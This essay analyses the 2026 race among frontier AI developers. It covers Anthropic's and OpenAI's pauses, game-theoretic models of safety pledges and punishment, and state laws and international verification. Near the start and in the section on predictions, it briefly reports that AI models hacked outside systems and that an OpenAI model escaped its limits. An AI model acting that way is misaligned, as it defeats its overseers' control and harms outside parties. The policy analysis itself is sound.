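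Customers would hardly have noticed the second pause. On September 29, in the middle of it, OpenAI presented a new personal assistant and other products at its annual event for software developers. According to Basu, the *New York Times* reported during Altman's speech that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began to hack outside systems. Altman also postponed OpenAI's sale of shares to the public, citing the amount of safety work left, although the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

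Anthropic's delay is a better test of whether a company will slow down when its rivals don't than OpenAI's September pause, because OpenAI had just lost control of a model and had reason to stop and repair its systems whatever its rivals did. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pretraining its next generation of models in January instead of November. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text and other data. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that no incident caused the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if its security and alignment work isn't good enough by January.

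Anthropic had also held back the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse, which postponed some launches. It was moving more than 100 technical employees to safety work. They came from the teams that make its models more capable, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research on future models.

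Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", since the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead and its rivals kept working, the delay would use up nearly half of it. The lead may shrink by less than that, because the company can keep improving its existing models during the delay.

The 14-day wait is more revealing because Amodei wants the law to impose a similar wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*, citing Reuters). Anthropic was willing to wait alone for less than a quarter of the time it wanted everyone to wait. On the incentive account, a developer that feared both the danger and its rivals would behave this way. So would a developer that wanted credit for a small sacrifice while asking the government for rules that restrained its competitors.

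The announcement did not obviously hurt Anthropic with investors either, although pressure from investors was supposed to be one of the main reasons no company could slow down. Its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading that day, but one morning's trading is weak evidence.

### What the others released

Meanwhile, other developers kept releasing models, and so did OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Date in 2026 | Developer | Model |
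|---|---|---|
| By September 13 | DeepSeek | V4.1-Flash |
| October 12 | Meta | Muse Wonder |
| October 23 | Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| November 9 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Mid-November | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Mid-November | Alibaba | Qwen4-Max |

On November 17, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, so the two developers that had slowed some of their work still led the field. On November 29, Google DeepMind, whose chairman had endorsed the September essay, credited a leap in its Gemini models to AI's role in improving itself. The next day, Amodei asked Congress for a speed limit on that process.

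The releases show that no visible industry-wide pause followed the September calls, but they don't prove that anyone broke a promise. A model released in October has usually been in preparation for months, and Amodei had said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, gave up some capability for safety. It removed material about cyberattacks from its training data, which lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model still scored far above its predecessor's 33 percent.

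In early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was also the strongest open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that it was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, the research group Epoch AI had estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months. Both estimates exclude the stronger models that closed developers have not released to the public.

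These gaps limit how far the leaders would slow down, even if they acted together. In the September essay, Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. A mandatory 90-day wait could use up nearly all of a lead of about three months. That is an upper limit, since developers could still use older models to work on new ones during the wait.

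*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry rejected the September essay. In it, Amodei had asked the US government not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. A country is unlikely to see a proposal as an offer of mutual restraint if the proposal is also meant to keep that country behind.

*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes at length a DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu, who felt the incentive to race personally. Liu writes low-level code that makes AI run faster and expects AI to match that work within a year. But Liu reasoned that if one researcher slacked off or sabotaged the training, other companies would build such models anyway, with the same result for Liu's career. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too," Liu concluded. Liu also distrusted Anthropic and OpenAI,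 and thought everyone should have cheap access to the most advanced AI. For someone with those views, a slowdown led by the leading companies may be worse than a race.

### How the predictions fared

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Leaders favor a joint slowdown | borne out |
| No developer slows down much on its own | contradicted, on a small scale |
| Developers move when they see more danger | borne out |
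| Developers move when they can check on rivals | untested |
| A developer that slows down loses ground | untested |
| Practices spread from developers that are doing well | untested |

The leaders of four competing companies endorsed a joint slowdown, and their employees had asked for a way to arrange one. In June, Anthropic had also become the first frontier developer to call for a global mechanism for coordinated pauses, according to 凤凰网. But Amodei still opposed a pause in November, calling it infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

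Anthropic's delay contradicts the idea that nobody slows down alone. A developer with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs of A and B would not have waited until January. But other versions of the incentive account allow for the delay. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a larger lead lets a developer take more precautions, and Anthropic was leading. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader may slow down because it expects its rival to do the same. The delay therefore counts against the prisoner's dilemma but not against the incentive account as a whole, which illustrates the weakness noted earlier in explanations whose payoffs can be chosen after the fact.

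The timing fits the prediction about danger. The employees published their statement a week after the first disclosure of a break-in, Amodei cited that incident in September, and OpenAI stopped training after another model escaped its limits. But OpenAI executives reportedly dismissed warnings that came months before the public incidents. People in the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han similarly ignored the size of a risk that would take effect only at the end. Companies may respond more to accidents than to estimates of danger. Accidents also bring political pressure, which could have moved the companies even if their own fear had not changed.

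No developer could yet verify that another had slowed down. By late November, outside evaluators had started work at Anthropic, and the White House accord favored similar arrangements elsewhere. That makes verification more likely, but nobody knows whether it would lead companies to slow down more.

It is also unknown whether slowing down makes a developer lose its position. OpenAI had the second-best public model in mid-November, but its September pause lasted only eleven days, which is too short to tell. The effects of Anthropic's delay will appear only when it releases its next models. Even a strong effect might not be visible this soon. In the earlier example of ten developers, the fast testers grew more than twice as fast, yet selection shortened the average test by only three days in a year, which is about one day in four months.

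The spread of practices is also hard to judge because companies can adopt similar positions without copying each other. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators on September 12, and six companies endorsed outside evaluators 17 days later. This could be the copying of careful practices that Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", but every company had seen the same break-ins and faced the same government, so they might have arrived at the idea independently. The endorsements also don't show that the companies put outside evaluators into practice.

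### Rival readings of the calls

David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, suspected a different motive on the day of the September essay. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote, "If you don't, we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture is when companies shape the rules that are supposed to restrain them. Large developers can afford evaluators, audits and risk assessments more easily than new companies can, so rules that require them could keep newcomers out.

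Sacks had proposed a fair test. A company that wanted only to burden its rivals would ask for rules and carry on as before. Anthropic did delay its next models, though it asked Congress for legislation in the same essay. Sacks still called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The six-week delay is evidence against the charge that Anthropic wanted only to burden its rivals, but a company might accept such a delay to get rules that protected its leading position for years. Amodei could also sincerely fear the technology and prefer a remedy that suited Anthropic.

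Other critics distrust the companies but want more regulation. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was claiming a potential market of $30 trillion as it prepared to sell shares. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) also warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI, and rejects Trump's view that no regulation is needed. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rely on product liability, which lets people sue over the harm a product causes, rather than on official approval of new models.

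Another explanation is that the companies wanted to prevent harsher regulation. The September essay appeared 52 days before the US midterm elections. Members of Congress were asking to stay in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety ahead of growth may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. If so, incentives still explain what the leaders said, but the danger they were responding to was political. Anthropic announced its delay almost four weeks after the vote, when a purely electoral motive would have weakened, though legislation was still a threat.

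Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the fears about AI were "becoming a panic". On that view, the leaders misjudged the danger. This also fits the incentive account, since people act on the risks they perceive. All these readings are versions of that account with different payoffs. Public statements can't show which is right, because a frightened, a calculating and a panicked executive might all write the same essay.

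### Why four months settle little

Only about a dozen developers compete at the frontier, and the decisions described here came mainly from two of them. In the little over four months between the employees' statement and early December, no frontier developer went out of business for being careful or careless, so the harsher form of selection could not be observed. One unusual executive may also explain much of the record. Amodei wrote both essays and runs the company that made the largest voluntary delay, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for the November proposals outside Anthropic.

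The companies also control most of the evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic reported their own pauses, and an outsider can't easily tell whether a model was late for safety reasons or for other reasons. A developer that slowed down or sped up without announcing it would not appear in this record.

Anthropic's next models will provide a better test of the selection account. If they arrive six weeks late and the company keeps its customers, slowing down will have done it little harm. If a rival takes the lead and Anthropic then drops its 14-day wait, the pressure to keep up will have ended a careful practice at the company that introduced it. If rivals adopt the wait while Anthropic is still ahead, and no new law or accident has given them another reason to do so, that would be the first sign in this episode of a safety practice that slows developers down spreading by imitation.

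## What each account implies for agreements and enforcement

Anthropic voluntarily waits 14 days before using a new frontier model in its research, but rivals don't have to do the same. Stronger remedies exist, but a remedy may change what developers want to do without much affecting which developers grow, or the other way around.

| Remedy | Works on the incentive account if | Works on the selection account if |
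|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledges | breaking a pledge costs more than it gains | developers that keep pledges do as well as those that never made any |
| Verified agreement among current leaders | each leader would catch the others cheating in time to respond | outsiders can't catch up |
| State penalties | the expected fine exceeds the gain from a violation | violators visibly do worse than others |
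| Limits on entry | having fewer rivals makes restraint worthwhile | careless newcomers stay out and some of the existing developers are careful |
| Customers and liability | managers expect unsafe models to cost them sales or lawsuits | unsafe developers actually lose sales or lawsuits |

### Voluntary pledges

A pledge that costs nothing to break doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, because A and B still do better by rushing, whatever they have signed. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, studied pledges that carry a penalty. They started from the model of safe and unsafe developers that produced the thresholds of 0.33 and 0.78, and added three rules:

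1. Before a race, each of two developers may offer to commit to safety. The commitment takes effect only if both offer.
2. A developer that commits and then acts unsafely loses speed. Either its partner punishes it, at some cost to the partner's own speed, or an outside institution does.
3. A developer that refuses to commit can be unsafe without penalty, but a partner that had offered to commit will then be unsafe too.

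Suppose the penalty is large enough to prevent cheating and committing does not itself reduce a developer's payoff. In the units used earlier, two committed developers get 1/2 each. If either refuses, both are unsafe and get k/2 each, where k is (1 − p)s. Offering to commit is therefore the better choice if k is below 1. When s is 1.5, this means a disaster risk above 0.33. Above that same risk, both developers also do better in a safe race than in an unsafe one. Below it, they refuse to commit, and neither is worse off as a result.

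Han and colleagues found a similar pattern when developers imitated one another. Openly unsafe developers prevailed at low risk, those that pledged to be safe and punished violators prevailed at intermediate risk, and those that were safe without a pledge prevailed at high risk. When punishment slowed the punisher as much as the offender, some developers that broke their pledges survived.

A penalty has to do more than cancel a cheat's speed advantage, because it starts only after the first violation, when the cheat is already ahead. An unsafe developer moves 1.5 steps per round and a safe one moves 1. A penalty of 1 step per round slows the cheat to half a step per round, so it loses the race. A penalty of half a step per round slows it only to the speed of its safe partner, so it keeps its half-step lead and wins. By the model's payoffs, cheating is then still profitable whenever the risk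 is below about 0.5.

The third rule is harder for real developers to follow, because each race in the model is between two developers, while real ones face several rivals at once. A company can't test the same AI system for three months in its race with one rival and three weeks in its race with another. If one of twelve developers refuses to commit, the other eleven must either stay safe and risk losing to it or drop their pledges. On the incentive account, they might make the pledge conditional on everyone signing, as in Artir's contract for the fish farmers. On the selection account, that condition is a weakness, because any newcomer could end the arrangement by not signing.

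Developers could also pledge to give up part of the prize. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, discusses the Windfall Clause, a proposal that developers commit in advance to sharing profits above 1 percent of world economic output. In the basic race model, a smaller prize barely reduces the incentive to race unsafely. If the winner gave away 90 percent of the prize, the risk at which an all-safe race becomes an equilibrium would fall only from 0.67 to 0.66, because an unsafe developer would still get the remaining tenth sooner and without sharing it. Dasdan also points out that sharing profits doesn't mean sharing military power.

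### A verified agreement among the leaders

Verification makes an agreement last if the other parties would discover cheating while they can still respond. Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma from the first table once for each new model, and treat the scores as amounts of money. Each tests fully until it discovers that the other is rushing, and then rushes forever. A developer that rushes in secret gets 4 per model instead of 3 until its rival finds out, and 2 instead of 3 afterward.

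If the rival discovers a violation after one release, the agreement holds as long as each release has at least a 50 percent chance of being followed by another. If discovery takes three releases, that chance has to be at least 79 percent. Inspections therefore help less as developers approach a breakthrough that might end the race.

Under the selection account, developers outside the agreement are a concern even if all the signatories comply. Suppose the signatories are three months ahead and slow to half speed, while an outsider continues at full speed. The outsider catches up in six months, however well inspections work. The signatories can then speed up again, or stay careful and fall behind.

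The two accounts imply different spending priorities. If the main danger is that A doubts B, the money should go to inspectors. If it is that a third developer will overtake them both, the money should go to bringing that developer into the agreement. Benefits that only members receive could help attract it. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) mentions shared safety tests and joint attempts to make models misbehave, and asks how such arrangements would change companies' willingness to take risks. If shared testing saved members money, outsiders might copy them just for the savings.

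### Penalties and rewards

Developers could punish one another without a state, for instance by reporting a careless rival or refusing to work with it. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, modelled this with safe developers that slow down any rival they have seen acting unsafely. Punishing slows the punisher as well. With s at 1.5 and a race of 100 steps, their formulas give these results for a population of punishers and unsafe developers:

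| Speed the punisher loses | Speed the unsafe rival loses | Race between the two | Imitation favors punishers over unsafe developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | the unsafe developer wins in 67 rounds | above a risk of 0.78 |
| 1 | 1 | the unsafe developer wins in 198 rounds | above 0.60 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | neither ever finishes | above 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 1 | the punisher wins | at any risk |

Punishment can work even when it is very wasteful. If it brings both developers to a complete stop, the unsafe one gains nothing by being unsafe, and safety is favored whenever it is better for the developers as a group.

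Punishment that is effective and places little burden on the punisher, as in the last row, can leave developers worse off. At a disaster risk of 10 percent, two unsafe developers would get 0.675 each and two safe ones 0.5. The punishers still take over because they win their races against unsafe rivals, and developers end up with about a quarter less than if they were all unsafe. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation, but their payoffs leave out harm to the public, and that harm could justify strict punishment even at a 10 percent risk.

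Relying on developers to punish each other has a weakness on both accounts. On the incentive account, a developer that catches a rival cheating may choose not to punish it, because doing so would slow its own progress. On the selection account, punishers can become rarer by chance while every developer is acting safely, just as copycats can. Enforcement by a state avoids both problems because the state isn't one of the competing developers.

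The two accounts imply different choices about how large a state's fines should be and how often it should catch violators. Suppose skipping a required test earns a developer an extra $20 million. A regulator could catch a quarter of violators and fine them $80 million each, or catch four-fifths and fine them $25 million each. The expected fine is $20 million either way, so a developer that cares only about the average would treat the two policies alike.

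A developer that copies successful rivals would not, because three in four violators are visibly $20 million ahead under the first policy, while four in five are $5 million behind under the second. If practices spread by copying, frequent detection matters more than large fines. The race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han supports the same conclusion for a different reason, which is that participants paid little attention to the size of a loss that might come at the end.

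Rewarding safe developers avoids over-regulation. Han and colleagues also modelled safe developers that help other safe developers go faster, for example by sharing knowledge or staff. If helping slows the helper by 1.5 units and speeds up its partner by 3, two helpers both move at 2.5, faster than an unsafe developer. Imitation then favors helpers over unsafe developers at any risk above 0.44. But safe developers that accept help without giving any do better still, so helpers remain rare and are useful mainly as an intermediate step when an unsafe population becomes safe.

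In the range where safety needs support, punishment usually reduced unsafe behavior more than rewards did. Han and colleagues therefore recommend strong penalties when the danger is known to be high, as with new aircraft and medical products, but rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is. This advice is hard to apply to AI, because people disagree about the danger and may learn how large it is only from a disaster.

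### Limits on entry

Governments could restrict who builds frontier AI by controlling the specialized chips it needs. On the incentive account, this helps by reducing the number of rivals. In the race model, two teams can both stay safe at lower levels of risk than ten can. But if two rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma, keeping everyone else out doesn't give either of them a reason to slow down.

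The selection account gives a stronger reason to limit entry. If chip controls leave 20 possible founders, and each has a 0.5 percent chance of starting a careless company, as assumed earlier, the chance that at least one does is about 10 percent. If cheaper training methods then raise the number of possible founders to 200, the chance rises to 63 percent. Dasdan expects chip controls to weaken in this way, because better algorithms reduce the hardware needed to reach a given level of capability.

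Limiting entry also preserves the habits of existing developers. If they all test for three weeks, a newcomer that would test for three months can't enter. A government that wanted safer practices to spread would do better to give chips to developers that pass inspections than to cap the number of developers. That rule would make safety a condition of survival and change existing developers' incentives too. It would also give large companies a reason to seek tests that only they could afford, which is the risk of regulatory capture that Sacks raised.

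The most extreme limit, a single global project, would end the race on either account because there would be no rivals to fear or to select among. Dasdan warns that it could concentrate power permanently, and that rival governments would have to agree on who controlled it.

### How flying and nuclear power became safer

Boudry and Friederich give aviation and nuclear power as examples of industries that grew safer under competition. Customers, regulators and courts influenced safety in these industries in different ways.

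Customers put strong pressure on airlines to improve safety, because crashes kill passengers and make the news. According to Boudry and Friederich, airlines compete by publishing their safety records and investigating every accident thoroughly. Customer pressure can explain less of the progress in nuclear power, since a household usually can't tell which reactor its electricity came from.

Regulation helped make aviation and nuclear power safer. In aviation, national and international rules contributed alongside better physics and engineering. Early critics of nuclear power predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would weaken safety standards, but the standards became stricter. Nuclear power now causes very few deaths per unit of energy, even counting its accidents. Boudry and Friederich add that some analysts think the rules have become excessive and have held back a technology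 that could have reduced air pollution and climate change. If those analysts are right, nuclear power is a real example of the over-regulation in Han and colleagues' model.

Liability can put a company out of business. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures at the airline, and the costly legal settlements that followed contributed to its bankruptcy. On the selection account, the industry became safer because a careless airline left it, while on the incentive account, it became safer because managers at other airlines saw what had happened to Pan Am. The case fits both accounts, and nobody has measured how much each effect contributed to airline safety.

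Boudry and Friederich give two reasons why AI may be harder to make safe than reactors or aircraft. The first is that AI has a wider range of uses. Nuclear regulators can study particular failures, such as a loss of coolant, but AI might help someone make a biological weapon, concentrate political power or seize resources on its own, and regulators would have to foresee each danger separately. The second is that developers often can't predict what their models will do, whereas engineers understand how reactors and aircraft work. Boudry and Friederich deny that either difference would make AI systems selfish. But they concede that regulation may not achieve for AI what it achieved for aircraft, which matters more for the race between developers.

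Customers may also be less effective at punishing careless developers. Han, Leibo and colleagues suggest that many severe AI risks fall first on developers and their immediate users, which would give users a reason to avoid careless companies. They also note that existing models of the race neglect users' trust. But if a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the patients never chose that model and can't punish its developer by switching to another.

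Liability covers such victims only up to what the developer can pay. If a company worth $1 billion causes $50 billion in damage, it loses at most a fiftieth of that amount, so its managers have too little reason to be careful. Bankruptcy would remove the company, but only after the damage. Requiring approval before sale avoids both problems. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues observe that vaccine developers can't collect their prize until they show that they followed the safety procedures, while AI developers can mostly just release their product.

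### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI that use some of these remedies. California's law, SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Its main duties apply to those who develop such models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties without enough detail, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments then brought it closer to California's law. Illinois enacted SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and became the first state to require outside audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

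| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Yearly independent audit | no | no | yes, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who can seek penalties | the state's attorney general | the state's attorney general | the state's attorney general |

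Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They may not punish safety staff who report serious dangers. New York allows 72 hours for incident reports and creates an office to evaluate large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

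The central duty in California's law resembles the pledge in Han, Lenaerts and colleagues' model, with the state as the punisher. Each developer writes its own promise, and the attorney general can sue if the developer breaks it. Unlike in the model, large developers must make a promise, but they can change it later. The law therefore doesn't forbid a race to the bottom, though it does make one public. For example, if A's framework requires 12 weeks of testing, A can reduce that to three as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

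The penalties are small. The smallest developer with the full duties has $500 million in annual revenue, or about $1.4 million a day, which is more than the maximum fine for one violation. Legislators had considered larger fines. California's maximum fell from $10 million to $1 million, according to a State Assembly analysis. New York's was once $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. On the incentive account, the fines alone will rarely outweigh the gain from an early release. Bad publicity and the risk of an employee speaking out may matter more.

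These laws change payoffs but hardly affect who may compete. None of them requires a developer to prove that its model is safe before releasing it, and a developer that pays its fines can keep operating. Smaller companies have fewer duties. In California, even a small frontier developer must report critical incidents, but the law fines only large ones. The legislature wanted to avoid burdening companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged that their models might pose catastrophic risks later. On the selection account, this exemption leaves room for careless newcomers, although it also keeps compliance costs from driving out small, careful ones.

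The laws also do little to help rivals verify one another's restraint. California requires large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. But those summaries are exempt from public-records requests, so B can't use them to check on A. Illinois's audits could do more, especially if customers and insurers came to prefer developers with good results. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the other two states have no equivalent audit requirement.

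The three states' laws have an advantage over an agreement among developers because they apply to newcomers who never signed anything. State lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40 percent of the US AI market (Dougherty 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard, because developers will offer the same models in those states as elsewhere. The standard would become a condition for competing only if a state could shut violators out of that market.

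### Obstacles to an international agreement

No such market rule binds rival governments that build AI for their own use. Dasdan compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and finds it harder to control in most respects. Inspectors can look for nuclear material and visit declared chemical plants, but developers can copy software instantly and present military research as civilian. Leading in AI also brings prestige, unlike using chemical weapons, which brings disgrace. Governments agreed to the treaties on chemical and nuclear weapons only after those weapons had been used. Armies used chemical weapons on a large scale in 1915, but governments didn't agree to a comprehensive ban until 1993. Governments might have to reach an agreement on the most dangerous AI before anyone uses it.

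These comparisons are Dasdan's judgments, not measurements, and Dasdan acknowledges that the argument for treating the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma is informal. Dasdan also describes what would count against it, such as a verifiable voluntary pause of at least 12 months that included the major developers. Anthropic's separate decision to start training its next models about six weeks late falls far short of that.

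Verifying an agreement on AI may be easier than verifying one on other software, because training a frontier model takes large numbers of chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes several ways to check on these chips. Inspectors could look for undeclared data centers and compare building plans with finished buildings to rule out hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. They could also question implausible explanations, such as an AI company's claim to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations.

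Developers could still defect secretly from an agreement by spreading training across many small sites. Inspections for large data centers would then find less, though whistleblowers and records of who holds each chip could still expose a violation. If thousands of ordinary consumer devices were enough for training, checks on AI chips would fail. States would also have much to gain by cheating, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a government might spend billions of dollars on evading detection. The paper deliberately leaves out enforcement, but on the incentive account, detection deters cheating only if violators face consequences.

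**Non-signatories** would remain a problem even if every party complied. Dasdan expects strict national rules to drive development to less careful countries, and software companies can move faster than factories. Verification can only check whether the parties keep their commitments, and outsiders have made none. The parties would need to control something outsiders need, such as chips or access to the parties' markets, or offer them enough to join. If they can do neither, under the selection account the agreement will shift AI development toward non-signatories.

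### Fatalism and faith in treaties

Selection favors whatever the surroundings reward, and laws, customers and courts are part of those surroundings. The formal models of selection don't support the conclusion that restraint is pointless because careless developers will win anyway, and Penrose's warning about biological analogies applies to readers who draw it. In the model by Han, Pereira and colleagues, safety spreads at a risk of 0.33, rather than 0.78, when punishment stops both developers. Carelessness also helped to bankrupt Pan Am.

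The coordination account can be pessimistic too. Dasdan explains the race through incentives and expects partial solutions to leave the problem "substantially intact". A prisoner's dilemma can seem as inescapable as evolution if one forgets that governments can change the payoffs. The selection account is pessimistic mainly about persuading individual developers to be careful when nothing protects them from careless rivals.

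The criticism that incentive-based accounts expect too much of treaties is unfair to Dasdan, who doubts that a treaty could be enforced. It applies better to models with a fixed set of players, such as the two firms of Fudenberg and Koh or the two countries of Abraham and colleagues. In those models, an agreement between the two players covers everyone, so no third developer can undo it. The models can be used to study whether two developers would keep an agreement, but not how long it would matter once others had entered the race.
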